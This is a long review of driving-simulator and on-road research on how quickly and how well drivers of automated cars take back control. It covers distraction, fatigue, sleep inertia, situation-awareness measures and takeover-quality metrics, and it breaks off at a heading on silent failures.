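A handheld device makes drivers less able to take over, more than less willing, because they have to find somewhere to put it. It also affects steering more than braking, because drivers can start braking with both hands full. Jarosch and colleagues report an experiment in which drivers were feeling for shapes inside a bag when the takeover request came. These drivers took about 0.7 seconds longer than drivers without a manual task when they had to change lanes, but no longer when they had to stop.

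Posture can matter even more. On a real road, drivers who had turned around to search a bag on the back seat needed 5.1 seconds on average to take over, while drivers doing other tasks needed between 3 and 3.6. Few experimenters have tested this, although turning to a child in the back is an obvious thing to do in a self-driving car.

Tasks that leave the hands free have smaller and less consistent effects. Conversation or mental arithmetic can keep a driver from understanding the traffic but can also keep the driver awake, and different experiments have found each effect. Jarosch and colleagues found that visual tasks affected the quality of the driver's maneuver more than its timing. Whether the driver chose the task may also matter. In a critical situation, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds when they had picked the task themselves and in 3.0 seconds when the experimenter had assigned the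 same type of task.

Above all, an alert has to be noticed. A warning light alone is a poor takeover request for someone looking at a tablet. In one experiment, 95 percent of distracted drivers had responded within 20.1 seconds when the request was purely visual and within 5.6 seconds when it was not. Once an alert includes sound or vibration, further refinements make little difference to takeover time. McDonald and colleagues cite a difference of 0.2 seconds between alerts that use several senses and alerts that use one. Zhang and colleagues found almost no average benefit from alerts that indicate where the hazard is, though such alerts might still help drivers choose a better maneuver. A badly designed alert can make takeovers slower, as did a display that explained the situation but covered the driver's view of the road.

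Other vehicles slow takeovers because drivers must check them before acting, but the delay does not grow steadily with traffic density. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and others in which young drivers without a task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy, so most of the increase came between light and medium traffic. In a later model by Gold and others, takeover time peaks at about 16 vehicles per kilometer and then falls. They suggest that drivers in dense traffic see at once that they cannot change lanes and so they brake, whereas drivers in moderate traffic have to decide what to do.

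### Practice and age

The second takeover in an experiment is about a second faster than the first, a large difference given that the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. By then, participants have learned what the alert sounds like, what kind of hazard follows it and that they should expect more takeovers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the 520 average takeover times come from drivers who had practiced within the hour.

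The mixed-effects model does not correct for this, because practice is not among the 18 features that Zhang and colleagues recorded. They also point out that experimenters leave participants who never respond out of the average. For both reasons, published takeover times underestimate how long an owner's first urgent takeover will take. Drivers can get some of the benefit of practice in advance, however. McDonald and colleagues report that drivers who had read or heard a description of the takeover process were faster on their first attempt than drivers who had not.

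Age makes little difference to takeover time, even though older people have slower simple reactions. Studies with older participants report somewhat longer takeover times (a correlation of 0.22), but they also tended to use less urgent scenarios. Six experiments compared age groups directly, for instance groups with average ages of 20 and 70, and showed no clear difference. Age was also not retained as a predictor in the mixed-effects model.

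Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence that takeover times reflect motivation as well as biological limits. An older driver may react more slowly but choose to act sooner, or may become less absorbed in the task. If so, age should matter most when drivers are not hurrying. The two experiments that Liang and colleagues compare fit this, though two experiments are limited evidence. In the urgent one, by Körber and others, older drivers took 2.41 seconds in light traffic and younger drivers took 2.58. In the unhurried one, in which drivers were reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

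Researchers have tested few people over 80. People who volunteer for a simulator study at 70 may also be unusually fit, so the absence of an age effect among participants does not show that age has no effect among older drivers in general.

### Tiredness and long drives

Zhang and colleagues left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive because too few studies had reported them. Later work has filled some of the gap. Liang and colleagues compiled 23 determinants of takeover time, and most of the ones they added to the lists in earlier reviews concern the driver. They also distinguish three easily confused states. Drowsiness is a strong inclination to sleep. Fatigue is exhaustion, which can come from hard mental work or long, boring monitoring. Arousal is the general level of activation of body and brain. A fatigued driver is not necessarily drowsy, but fatigue lowers arousal,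 and if this goes on long enough the driver becomes drowsy.

The length of a drive appears to start affecting takeovers somewhere between half an hour and an hour in. In two experiments that Jarosch and colleagues describe, some drivers did a monotonous monitoring task while others played a quiz. After 25 minutes, the two groups took over equally well. After 50 minutes, the monitoring group took 1.18 seconds to look at the road and 2.33 seconds to brake, while the quiz players took 0.85 and 1.71 seconds. Four drivers in the monitoring group and two quiz players hit an obstacle, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

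UDV's *Tiredness and level 3* describes in more detail how tiredness builds up. Sixty people aged 18 to 87 drove in a static simulator, half with automation and half by hand. Half of each group had slept about five hours the night before and drove late in the evening. The others had slept about eight hours and drove during the day. None had a non-driving task. Every five minutes, trained assessors rated each driver's tiredness from signs such as yawning and how long the eyelids stayed closed.

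| Group | Time until half were moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Automation, short of sleep | About 20 minutes |
| Automation, rested | About 35 minutes |
| Manual driving, short of sleep | About 40 minutes |
| Manual driving, rested | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

Rested people who only watched the automation thus became tired slightly sooner than sleep-deprived people who were driving. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* similarly reports that supervising a self-driving car made people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules sleepier than driving by hand did. They also fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly.

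The effect on takeovers was smaller than the effect on tiredness. When the car in the UDV experiment prompted moderately tired drivers to take over in heavy rain, 90 percent had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 3 to 4 seconds and had switched off the automation within 6 to 7 seconds. These times were no slower than those of the alert but heavily distracted drivers in UDV's earlier experiment. The tired drivers also coped with a braking car ahead about as well as manual drivers did. They took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and the speedometer, as the distracted drivers had.

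UDV nevertheless recommends that a Level 3 drive without another activity last no longer than 15 minutes. This limit is based on tiredness ratings, which rose markedly between 10 and 15 minutes, not on any failure to take over. It seems cautious for drivers who will get a loud alert, but it is easier to defend for drivers who have to notice a problem themselves, since no alert will rouse them.

Other results on fatigue are also mixed. McDonald and colleagues cite three experiments in which fatigued drivers were no slower than alert ones, and another in which drivers looked up later after 20 minutes than after 5 but took over just as quickly. Most of these experiments tested moderately tired drivers and gave clear alerts, so they provide little evidence about drivers who are nodding off.

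Drowsiness complicates the case against non-driving tasks. In one 15-minute drive, a quiz kept drowsiness low, while people with nothing to do became drowsy. A task on a mounted screen adds about 0.3 seconds to takeover time on average, while 50 minutes of monotony added about 0.6 seconds to braking time. For long drives, it may be safer to give the driver something interesting to do on a screen that the car can switch off.

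### Waking a sleeping driver

A Level 3 driver is supposed to remain able to respond, which rules out sleep. But Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, report that half the participants in a simulator study of a Level 3 system slept during it. Manufacturers might allow naps at Level 4, where the car can manage without the driver within set limits. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) objects to using the existing data for either case, because the few seconds that distracted drivers need are not enough for someone who has to wake up, adjust the seat and recover.

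Recovery takes time because of sleep inertia, the period of grogginess and slow thinking after waking. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to confirm that drivers were in stable sleep before the takeover. The drivers made errors when they took over, and their manual driving was impaired afterwards. *Resync* (2021) summarizes two experiments by Wörle and others in which sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds. This is a longer delay than the 1.19 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers who only had their eyes closed. Sixty seconds appeared to be enough time for drivers to take over after sleeping, but those given 15 seconds drove significantly worse.

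Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) examined whether the depth of sleep matters in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before and brought them to a simulator in the evening. On different days, they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a reclined seat while the car drove itself. An alarm then woke them, the seat moved upright, and they had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel and drive on by hand. For comparison, each person also took over after listening to a podcast for five minutes.

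The length of the nap made little difference, but the stage of sleep just before the alarm mattered. Takeover times increased most after the lightest stage, when people were just dozing. After deeper sleep the increase was not statistically significant, but drivers made more errors. Their hearts also beat faster, although their EEG still showed the slow waves typical of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suspect stress, since these people had to act at once while still groggy. Heart rate could therefore be a very misleading measure of whether a driver is ready to take over.

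The study had only 24 participants, which limits what it can show, and the podcast drive always came before a nap, so the order may have affected the comparison. The road was also straight and empty at takeover, and pressing a button requires no judgment about traffic. An experimenter who recorded only the button press would have worried most about the dozing participants and missed the driving errors of those who had been more deeply asleep.

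## Testing how soon the supervisor understands the situation

A hand on the wheel 2 seconds after a takeover request shows only that the driver noticed the request and had a hand free, because reaching for the wheel requires no information about traffic. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes 97 people taking over in British driving simulators after two to four minutes of automated driving. Those with mobile phones tended to take over quickly, so they would seem well prepared if judged by takeover time alone, but they often kept using the phone as they started to drive.

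### Questions, reconstructions and hidden hazards

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, so experimenters infer it from what people can report or where they look. The most widely used method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screen and asks questions, such as how fast the car was going or whether the car ahead was signaling. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records. Separate questions can cover perception, understanding and anticipation.

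The main objection to SAGAT is that it also tests memory, because people forget parts of the scene while they answer. The experimenter also decides in advance which facts matter. Participants who have answered the questions once know what to look for next time. Freezing the scene ends the takeover, so the experimenter can't observe how the participant would have driven.

Alternatively, participants can rebuild the scene by placing cars on an overhead map of the road, which gives an error in meters instead of a right or wrong answer. But converting the view from the driver's seat into one from above takes spatial skill, and people get credit for remembering distant cars that do not affect what they should do. A simple distance score can also rank mistakes badly. With lanes 3.5 meters wide, putting a car in the wrong lane adds only 3.5 meters of error, while misjudging a distant car's position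 by 20 meters adds 20, even though the lane mistake is the one that could cause a collision.

Eye tracking doesn't rely on the driver's memory or interrupt the driving. The experimenter includes a latent hazard, a place from which danger could emerge, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, and records whether the driver looks there. Since no danger is visible yet, a driver who looks has probably anticipated it. However, a driver can also look at the van by chance or without thinking of pedestrians.

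Glances at mirrors are easier to count, although their meaning is less clear. Participants in the Department for Transport experiment rarely checked their mirrors after the request and mostly watched the road and the speedometer. Looking ahead was a reasonable priority because they were approaching roadworks or leaving a traffic jam, and the expected response was to change speed. The lack of mirror checks therefore does not necessarily indicate poor awareness.

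### Positions before speeds

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, used reconstruction to measure how awareness grows with viewing time. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips, seen from a car traveling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, with four or six cars around it. Clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a map and marked whether each was slower than, as fast as or faster than their own. For each clip, half the participants saw a longer version than the other half, with the same ending, so the experimenters could separate the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the scene.

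Participants needed only about 3 seconds to get the lanes right. Their mistakes about the number of cars decreased as the clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and they placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

This order makes sense because a driver can tell which of three lanes a car is in from a single glance, but judging its speed requires finding the car and then seeing it again a moment later. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds they looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked mostly at the road.

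The speeds in these clips were also unusually hard to judge. The other cars differed from the participant's car by at most 2.5 m/s, and some by only 1.25 m/s. At the smaller difference, a car gains less than 9 meters in 7 seconds, which is hard to see from a distance. In a later experiment with differences of 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), speed errors in clips without a hazard decreased as viewing time increased from 1 to 3 seconds, then hardly changed up to 9 seconds. The 20-second figure therefore does not apply to judging speed in general. A car approaching fast from behind, which is the greatest danger in a lane change, should be easier to recognize if the driver looks in the mirror.

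The 7-second figure for counting cars is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues chose it because they found no statistically significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds, but they had set a strict threshold because they were comparing 15 pairs of clip lengths. The improvement from 7 to 20 seconds was moderate, with an effect size of 0.54. From 9 to 20 seconds it was only 0.09, so 9 seconds seems a better estimate of when counting levels off.

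Participants judged their own awareness poorly. Those who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not reliably make more mistakes, so asking drivers whether they feel ready cannot replace testing what they know.

### The shape of the curve

In *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2017), the researchers fitted curves to the counting errors from this experiment. After $t$ seconds of viewing, the average error as a fraction of the cars present was approximately

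$$f_4(t) = 0.018 + 0.261\,e^{-0.824t}$$

with four surrounding cars and

$$f_6(t) = 0.072 + 0.148\,e^{-0.328t}$$

with six. The constant at the start of each formula is the error that remains however long people look. The exponential term is the error that looking removes, quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Viewing time | Error with four cars | Error with six cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13% | 18% |
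| 3 s | 4% | 13% |
| 7 s | 2% | 9% |
| 20 s | 2% | 7% |

Removing 90 percent of the removable error takes $\ln(10)/0.824$, or 2.8 seconds, with four cars, and $\ln(10)/0.328$, or 7.0 seconds, with six. In the model, people can make only a limited visual effort, so a busier scene both slows the growth of awareness and lowers the level it eventually reaches.

Each curve has three constants fitted to only six clip lengths, so a good fit is weak evidence that awareness grows exponentially. The curves also describe only counting, one of the easier things a driver has to do.

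### Anticipating a hidden hazard

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, used a driving simulator to compare supervisors with people who had been driving all along, which viewing clips does not do. While the car drove itself, participants worked on a task inside the car for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. A tone then signaled them to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. A control group drove by hand throughout.

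The manual drivers detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than the drivers who had 4 seconds. Supervisors needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as the manual drivers did. Manual drivers' performance is a more useful standard than the point where a curve flattens, because it shows what drivers ordinarily achieve. But an experiment can miss a real difference between groups, so 8 seconds is better treated as a minimum than as a safe allowance.

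Vlakveld and others at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, tested shorter intervals in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* (2018). Fifty people played a game on a tablet during a simulator trip of about 45 minutes. At each of eight latent hazards, they received a takeover request either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to drive manually, depending on their group. The 4-second group looked at 29 percent of the hazards and the 6-second group at 47 percent.

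Two seconds made a large difference, but drivers with 6 seconds still missed more than half the hazards. Automation may not have caused all of these misses, since manual drivers also overlook latent hazards and this experiment had no manual group. None of the eight hazards materialized, so participants may also have learned that they did not need to look.

### Adding an impending crash

A visible danger might help a driver make sense of the scene, much as chess players remember positions from real games better than random ones. It might also draw the driver's attention away from everything else, as a weapon can do to a crime witness. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested both ideas on 32 engineering students. In 16 of the 28 clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill and the clip ended less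 than a second before a crash. Participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

The crash affected awareness only in the 1-second clips, where participants placed the other cars less accurately. At the end of those clips, 10 percent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 percent when there was none. In clips of 3 seconds or more, participants rebuilt the scene about equally well with and without a hazard.

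Choosing what to do was harder than recognizing that something was wrong. In clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly 75 to 80 percent of the time when there was a hazard and about 95 percent of the time when there was none. Longer clips did not improve choices much when there was a hazard, probably because it became clear only at the end which lanes were blocked. Of the 110 wrong choices in the hazard clips, 76 were cautious ones, in which the participant chose to brake but could have steered around the car. When one neighboring lane was blocked and the other free, participants chose the blocked lane in only 4 of 251 responses.

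Even these success rates overstate how well drivers would do in a real emergency. Participants had up to 5 seconds to choose after the clip ended and took about 2 seconds on average, by which time a real driver would have crashed.

Awareness and good decisions were only loosely related. Participants who judged speeds better also tended to choose better (a correlation of −0.43 between speed errors and correct decisions), but accuracy about the number and positions of cars made almost no difference. In 31 percent of the cases where participants correctly steered right, they did not place a car nearby in the blocked left lane when reconstructing the scene afterwards. Some may have noticed the car but been unable to recall where it was, while others may have chosen correctly by luck or habit. The quality of a driver's reconstruction therefore does not prove whether the driver would act well or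 badly.

### Planned exits

A car that follows a route can request a takeover long before it has to leave the motorway. In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) tested 12 time budgets from 6 to 60 seconds in an online experiment and analysed data from 30 people. Participants played a number puzzle on their phones until they heard a spoken request, then pressed the spacebar when they felt able to take over and exit safely. The video then froze, and they answered 12 questions about two cars ahead and their own car’s speed and turn signal.

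| Time budget | Average takeover time | Perception correct | Understanding correct | Anticipation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4.5 s | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 8 s | 7.0 s | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| 10 s | 7.2 s | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 16 s | 11.0 s | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 30 s | 17.0 s | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 60 s | 26.8 s | 80% | 56% | 66% |

Someone who guessed among the definite answers would get a little over 40 percent of the perception questions right, so the score of 48 percent at 8 seconds is close to chance. Participants also took over before they understood the scene, even when they could have waited. With a 10-second budget, they had almost 3 seconds left on average when they pressed the spacebar, yet they got more than a third of all the questions wrong.

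Tan and Zhang concluded that awareness levels off with budgets of 16 to 30 seconds. Their statistical model adjusts for how far the car was from the exit at takeover, because drivers who were closer to it knew more. The unadjusted figures in the table show understanding falling after 16 seconds. These may be more relevant to a designer, because an early request leads drivers to take over further from the exit.

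The design could also partly explain the peak at 16 seconds, because each time budget had its own road scene. Tan and Zhang acknowledged this limitation in an earlier account, *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*. A third of participants missed the exit with 8 seconds but only a tenth with 6, which suggests that some scenes were harder than others.

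Much of the difference between Tan and Zhang's 16 seconds and the 7 to 12 seconds in the 2017 clips comes from what the two experiments timed, although Tan and Zhang attributed it to their more demanding task. Their 16 seconds ran from the request to the motorway exit, but participants were questioned when they took over, after 11 seconds on average. The two results roughly agree if both are measured from the request to the test of awareness.

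### Whether 7 seconds is enough

In the summary of their 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues state that distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. They base this figure on the clips from 2017, but the participants in 2017 had no distracting task. These participants looked at a cross on the screen for 5 seconds before each clip and knew what they would have to remember.

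The viewing time in such an experiment starts when participants are already looking at the scene, but a real driver first has to look up. In the experiment by UDV, 90 percent of highly distracted drivers had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds. For a driver that slow, 7 seconds of viewing would end 10 to 11 seconds after the takeover request.

| What the driver has to know | Conditions | Is 7 seconds enough? |
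|---|---|---|
| Which lane each car is in | Viewing a simple highway scene | Yes, about 3 s |
| How many cars there are | Viewing four to six cars | Nearly |
| Where the cars are | Viewing four to six cars | No, up to 12 s |
| Which cars are faster or slower | Speed differences under 10 km/h | No, 20 s or more |
| Where a hidden hazard could emerge | After a distracting task | No, at least 8 s |
| How to leave the motorway | After a phone game, in light traffic | No, about 11 s before takeover |

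Most of these figures are probably better than the average driver would achieve. Lu and colleagues recruited participants at an engineering university for both sets of clips, and engineering students tend to have above-average spatial skills. In the 2017 experiment, people who drove more often were more accurate at placing cars and judging speeds, so occasional drivers may need longer. No participant was older than 31 in that experiment or older than 53 in Tan and Zhang's. Older drivers take over about as fast as younger ones, but that does not show that they understand the scene as soon.

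The road scenes in the 2017 clips were also simple, with no bends and no cars braking or changing lanes. Lu and colleagues rejected any general recommendation for how early a takeover request should come, because they found large differences between scenes with the same number of cars. In an earlier experiment, experienced drivers watched clips containing latent hazards after a short distracting task. SWOV concluded that the laboratory was too unlike real traffic to show how long awareness stays impaired on the road.

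## Judging how well control is resumed

How well drivers understand the traffic does not fully determine how well they drive, so experimenters also have to measure what the car does after the takeover, and many have not. Cao and colleagues assessed the full text of 107 papers on takeovers and excluded 21 because they contained no objective measure of takeover quality. Soares, Lobo and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021). All 36 reported takeover times, but only nine reported a time to collision and only eight a crash rate.

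### How the measures disagree

| Measure | What the experimenter calculates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of takeovers that end in a crash | A near miss counts as a success |
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of the gap divided by the closing speed | Leaves out vehicles behind and alongside |
| Peak acceleration | Hardest braking or swerving | Hard braking may be the right response |
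| Lane position | Average distance from the lane center | A small deviation may not matter |
| Steering variability | Spread of lane positions, or number of quick steering corrections | A low value may mean that nobody is steering yet |

Collisions matter most, but small experiments measure them poorly. Four of the eight studies that reported crash rates recorded no crashes. If none of 20 drivers crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). Experimenters therefore also need to know how close the drivers who did not crash came to crashing.

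Experimenters usually judge how well a driver resumes control by the minimum time to collision during the maneuver. A car traveling at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 40 meters away, for example, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. A driver can keep the minimum high by braking as hard as possible, but *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* points out that abrupt braking puts pressure on the drivers behind and raises the risk of a crash.

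Suppose a supervisor traveling at 120 km/h brakes at 7 m/s², about the average peak for drivers with a 5-second budget in the BMW experiment. Another car follows one second (33 meters) behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car covers 50 meters before it starts to slow down, 17 meters more than the gap, so it hits the first. If the supervisor braked at only 3 m/s², the driver behind could stop easily. But the supervisor would need 185 meters to stop, and the obstacle in the experiment was only about 167 meters away at the takeover request.

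A hard stop would look like a good takeover if judged only by the time to the obstacle, and a poor one if judged only by peak acceleration. The experiment would miss any rear-end crash it caused unless the simulation included a car behind.

### How long steering and gaze take to settle

Experimenters often stop measuring once the driver has avoided the hazard. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) instead followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They analyzed data from 37 experienced drivers on a gently curving motorway in the University of Leeds simulator. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the center of the road for at least 10 seconds. On both drives, the automation came back on after the minute of manual driving.

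For the first 10 seconds after the takeover, drivers kept a steady lane position and made few steering corrections. Weaving and steering corrections then increased sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers had not properly resumed control in the first 10 seconds, although a recording that ended there would have shown excellent lane keeping.

Drivers' gaze depended more on the type of handover. After a scheduled handover, the share of time they spent looking at the center of the road was fairly steady. After a handover triggered by inattention, that share rose for 15 to 20 seconds, dropped again and remained erratic for about 40 seconds. Averaged over the minute, the two shares were almost the same (73 and 72 percent), so the average alone would have hidden the difference.

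Drivers made more steering corrections after scheduled handovers than after those triggered by inattention. Frequent corrections usually indicate a demanding drive, but Merat and colleagues interpreted them as a sign of more active control. They also described lane keeping as better after scheduled handovers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers slowed to a significantly lower average speed after handovers triggered by inattention (26.5 m/s) than after scheduled ones (29.5 m/s), perhaps because inattentive drivers were slower to press the accelerator.

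The comparison cannot separate the effects of surprise and inattention. Drivers could anticipate a scheduled handover, but they were also more likely to be watching the road when it came. The other type happened only when they were looking away. The 10-second delay is also much longer than most takeover times. The only status display Merat and colleagues describe is a small panel below the speedometer, so some drivers may not have noticed at once that the automation was off.

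The 40-second figure is a weak basis for a time budget. No drive was manual throughout, so it is unclear how much these drivers normally weave, and a driver may be safe before their steering has fully settled. The result better supports recording at least a minute of driving after each takeover.

### Equally fast but less precise

In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested whether distraction can worsen a takeover without delaying it. They analyzed data from 79 drivers in Daimler's simulator. Most wrote an email, read the news or watched a video on a mounted touch screen, while a control group of 11 had no task. In one of the four takeovers, the lane markings faded in a bend and drivers had 4 seconds before the automation switched off. As soon as it was off, a gust of wind began to push the car left.

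All groups put their hands on the wheel about equally fast, and the time until the automation was off did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.06). But over the next 10 seconds, news readers were on average 28 cm from the center of the lane and video watchers 29 cm, compared with 20 cm for the control group, which had no task. News readers also had higher sideways acceleration than the control group.

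The finding that distraction did not delay drivers needs some qualification. More than a third of the drivers let the 4 seconds run out, and the experimenters could not record times longer than that. Among those who acted sooner, video watchers took 3.02 seconds and the control group 1.86. More than half of the video watchers ran out of time, so the gust hit them before they had begun to steer, which may explain some of their extra drift. News readers ran out of time no more often than the control group, so they are the clearer example of drivers who took over as fast but steered less well.

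The loss of precision was also small. A car 1.9 meters wide has 80 cm on each side in a 3.5-meter lane, so a driver 29 cm off center still has about half a meter on the nearer side. Drivers' impressions of how distracting a task was did not predict how far they drifted either. They rated email the most distracting task and video the least, but those who wrote email did not drift significantly more than the control group.

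In another takeover, the lane was about to end and the car had already slowed down. Before any request, 36 percent of the drivers without a task took over, compared with 11 percent of email writers, 5 percent of video watchers and none of the news readers. Drivers who see a problem coming may be the safest, but those who act before the request have no takeover time to report.

### Which drivers crashed

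Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, studied takeovers that could end in a crash. They divided 75 drivers into five groups and varied how much each group could see while the car drove itself. Two groups had a clear view, and one of these also had to repeat numbers aloud. For the other three, the road scene was covered by a light gray filter, an opaque filter, or an opaque filter with quiz questions on it. When the view cleared, a flashing symbol prompted drivers to check the road and decide for themselves whether to take over. In two of the six events on each drive, the car ahead braked hard 3 seconds later.

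Louw and colleagues separately timed when drivers switched off the automation and when they first clearly tried to avoid the crash, because drivers often touched the brake or the wheel without taking evasive action.

| What drivers could see | Automation off | Evasive action begins |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view, repeating numbers | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Light filter | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
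| Opaque filter with quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Opaque filter | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Drivers who had seen less switched off the automation later, but the groups did not differ significantly in when they began to avoid the crash. How critical the situation had become when the driver acted predicted a collision, but a slow takeover did not. Louw and colleagues measured criticality by dividing the closing speed by the gap, which gives the inverse of the time to collision and approximates how fast the car ahead appears to grow. In all 16 collisions, the driver began to act when this value was above about 0.3 per second, or less than roughly 3.3 seconds from impact.

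Drivers who acted late crashed more, but switching the automation off early did not make drivers act early. All the drivers who crashed had only braked, while some who acted equally late avoided a crash by steering, which can still work at high speed when it is too late to stop. Scoring every hard swerve as a poor takeover would therefore penalize the maneuver that saved these drivers. Louw and colleagues found that drivers generally braked or steered faster when the situation was more critical, and they argue that quality should be judged relative to the situation.

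Where drivers looked may have contributed to the crashes. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers found that the groups first looked at different parts of the road, but that these differences disappeared within 2 seconds. They also found that drivers who crashed had more scattered gaze, which they suggest may have delayed braking, though they say the link needs further work. The experiment could not establish this link, as there were 16 collisions, all in the first of the two critical events. Practice may also have prevented some crashes. Half the drivers had already met similar events in a manual drive, and the other half had three quarters of the collisions.

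### The pooled evidence

Soares and colleagues sorted 150 average takeover times from their 36 studies into four groups according to experimental conditions. Two of the groups had almost the same average takeover time, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds, but their average crash rates were 15.4 and 1.7 percent. Experiments in the first group more often required a non-driving task, and they gave drivers slightly longer time budgets on average.

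These crash rates come from only ten and eight experimental conditions, and the studies differed in many other ways, so the non-driving tasks may not have caused the difference. Still, the comparison shows that crash rates can differ widely when the average takeover time is about 2.6 seconds.

In some experiments, slower takeovers did coincide with more crashes. Soares and colleagues cite three in which drivers with harder non-driving tasks took over later and collided more often. In the 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, where only braking could prevent a crash, 45 percent of drivers with the riskiest gaze behavior collided, compared with 15 percent of those with the safest.

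Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled experiments on Level 3 automation only. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), Weaver and DeLucia tested the effects of the time budget, non-driving tasks and the information drivers receive during the takeover. They found that the time budget affects the outcome of a takeover as well as its timing. A shorter budget can make takeovers faster but worse, which is another reason not to judge a system by takeover time alone.

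The speed of a takeover does not show that it was safe. Exceeding the time budget is a failure, but a driver who takes over in time may still brake in front of another car, drift out of the lane or crash. A carmaker that presents only takeover times has therefore not shown that drivers can serve as a reliable fallback for its system.

### Awareness and spare capacity

Situation awareness seems the obvious alternative to speed as a measure of a good takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* compared it with spare capacity, a driver's ability to handle the task minus what the task demands. In the experiment, 57 drivers went through nine scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task. In each scenario, they had 7 seconds to take over and change lanes around a collision ahead. The experiment produced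 466 usable takeovers.

The researchers measured awareness and spare capacity through eye tracking and questionnaires after each takeover. They trained a statistical model to predict performance from driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style, then checked how much adding awareness or spare capacity reduced the typical prediction error.

| Predicted measure | Error reduction from awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
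|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 10% | Not significant |
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | Not significant |
| Time to first conscious input | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10% |
| Peak acceleration | Not significant | 14% |
| Peak deceleration | Not significant | 13% |
| Minimum time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |

Awareness helped to predict drivers' quick first reactions, while spare capacity better predicted how abruptly they steered, accelerated and braked. Adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity barely changed the predictions of takeover quality.

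This does not show that spare capacity causes smooth driving, because drivers rated their own ability and the task's difficulty after the takeover, and someone who has just swerved violently is likely to say it was hard. The eye-tracking measures also overlap. The researchers counted frequent glances at the mirrors as a sign of awareness, but long or repeated mirror checks as a sign of low spare capacity. They did not examine how the two factors were related, so some of what they attributed to spare capacity could equally reflect awareness. Drivers' satisfaction is an even worse guide to how well they took over, since the more satisfied drivers tended to check their mirrors only briefly.

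The evidence that awareness itself improves takeovers is limited. *Multidimensional Assessment* cites studies in which more aware drivers took over more safely. It also cites two, by Agrawal and Peeta (2021) and Jia, Huang and Du (2024), in which awareness did not reliably improve takeover quality. Even in the studies that found a link, a third factor, such as driving experience, could have made drivers both more aware and safer at taking over.

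Louw and colleagues came closer to a causal test because they controlled what drivers could see. But every driver had a clear view for 3 seconds before the car ahead braked, and differences in gaze had disappeared by then. Drivers who had seen nothing may have caught up, so the similar outcomes don't show that awareness is unimportant. A better test would give some drivers information about the surrounding traffic just before an urgent takeover, keep the task and time budget the same for everyone, and compare collisions. The experimenter would also have to confirm that the informed drivers knew more when they began to act.

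## Testing failures that come without a warning

In most takeover experiments, a tone or flashing symbol warns drivers that they may have to act. In a silent failure, the automation misses a hazard or steers wrongly without an alert, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Wang (2026) points out in *From Awareness to Intent* that researchers have mostly studied takeovers that begin with a request, although silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars. The safety of these cars depends on the driver noticing such failures.

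### Slow responses and missing ones

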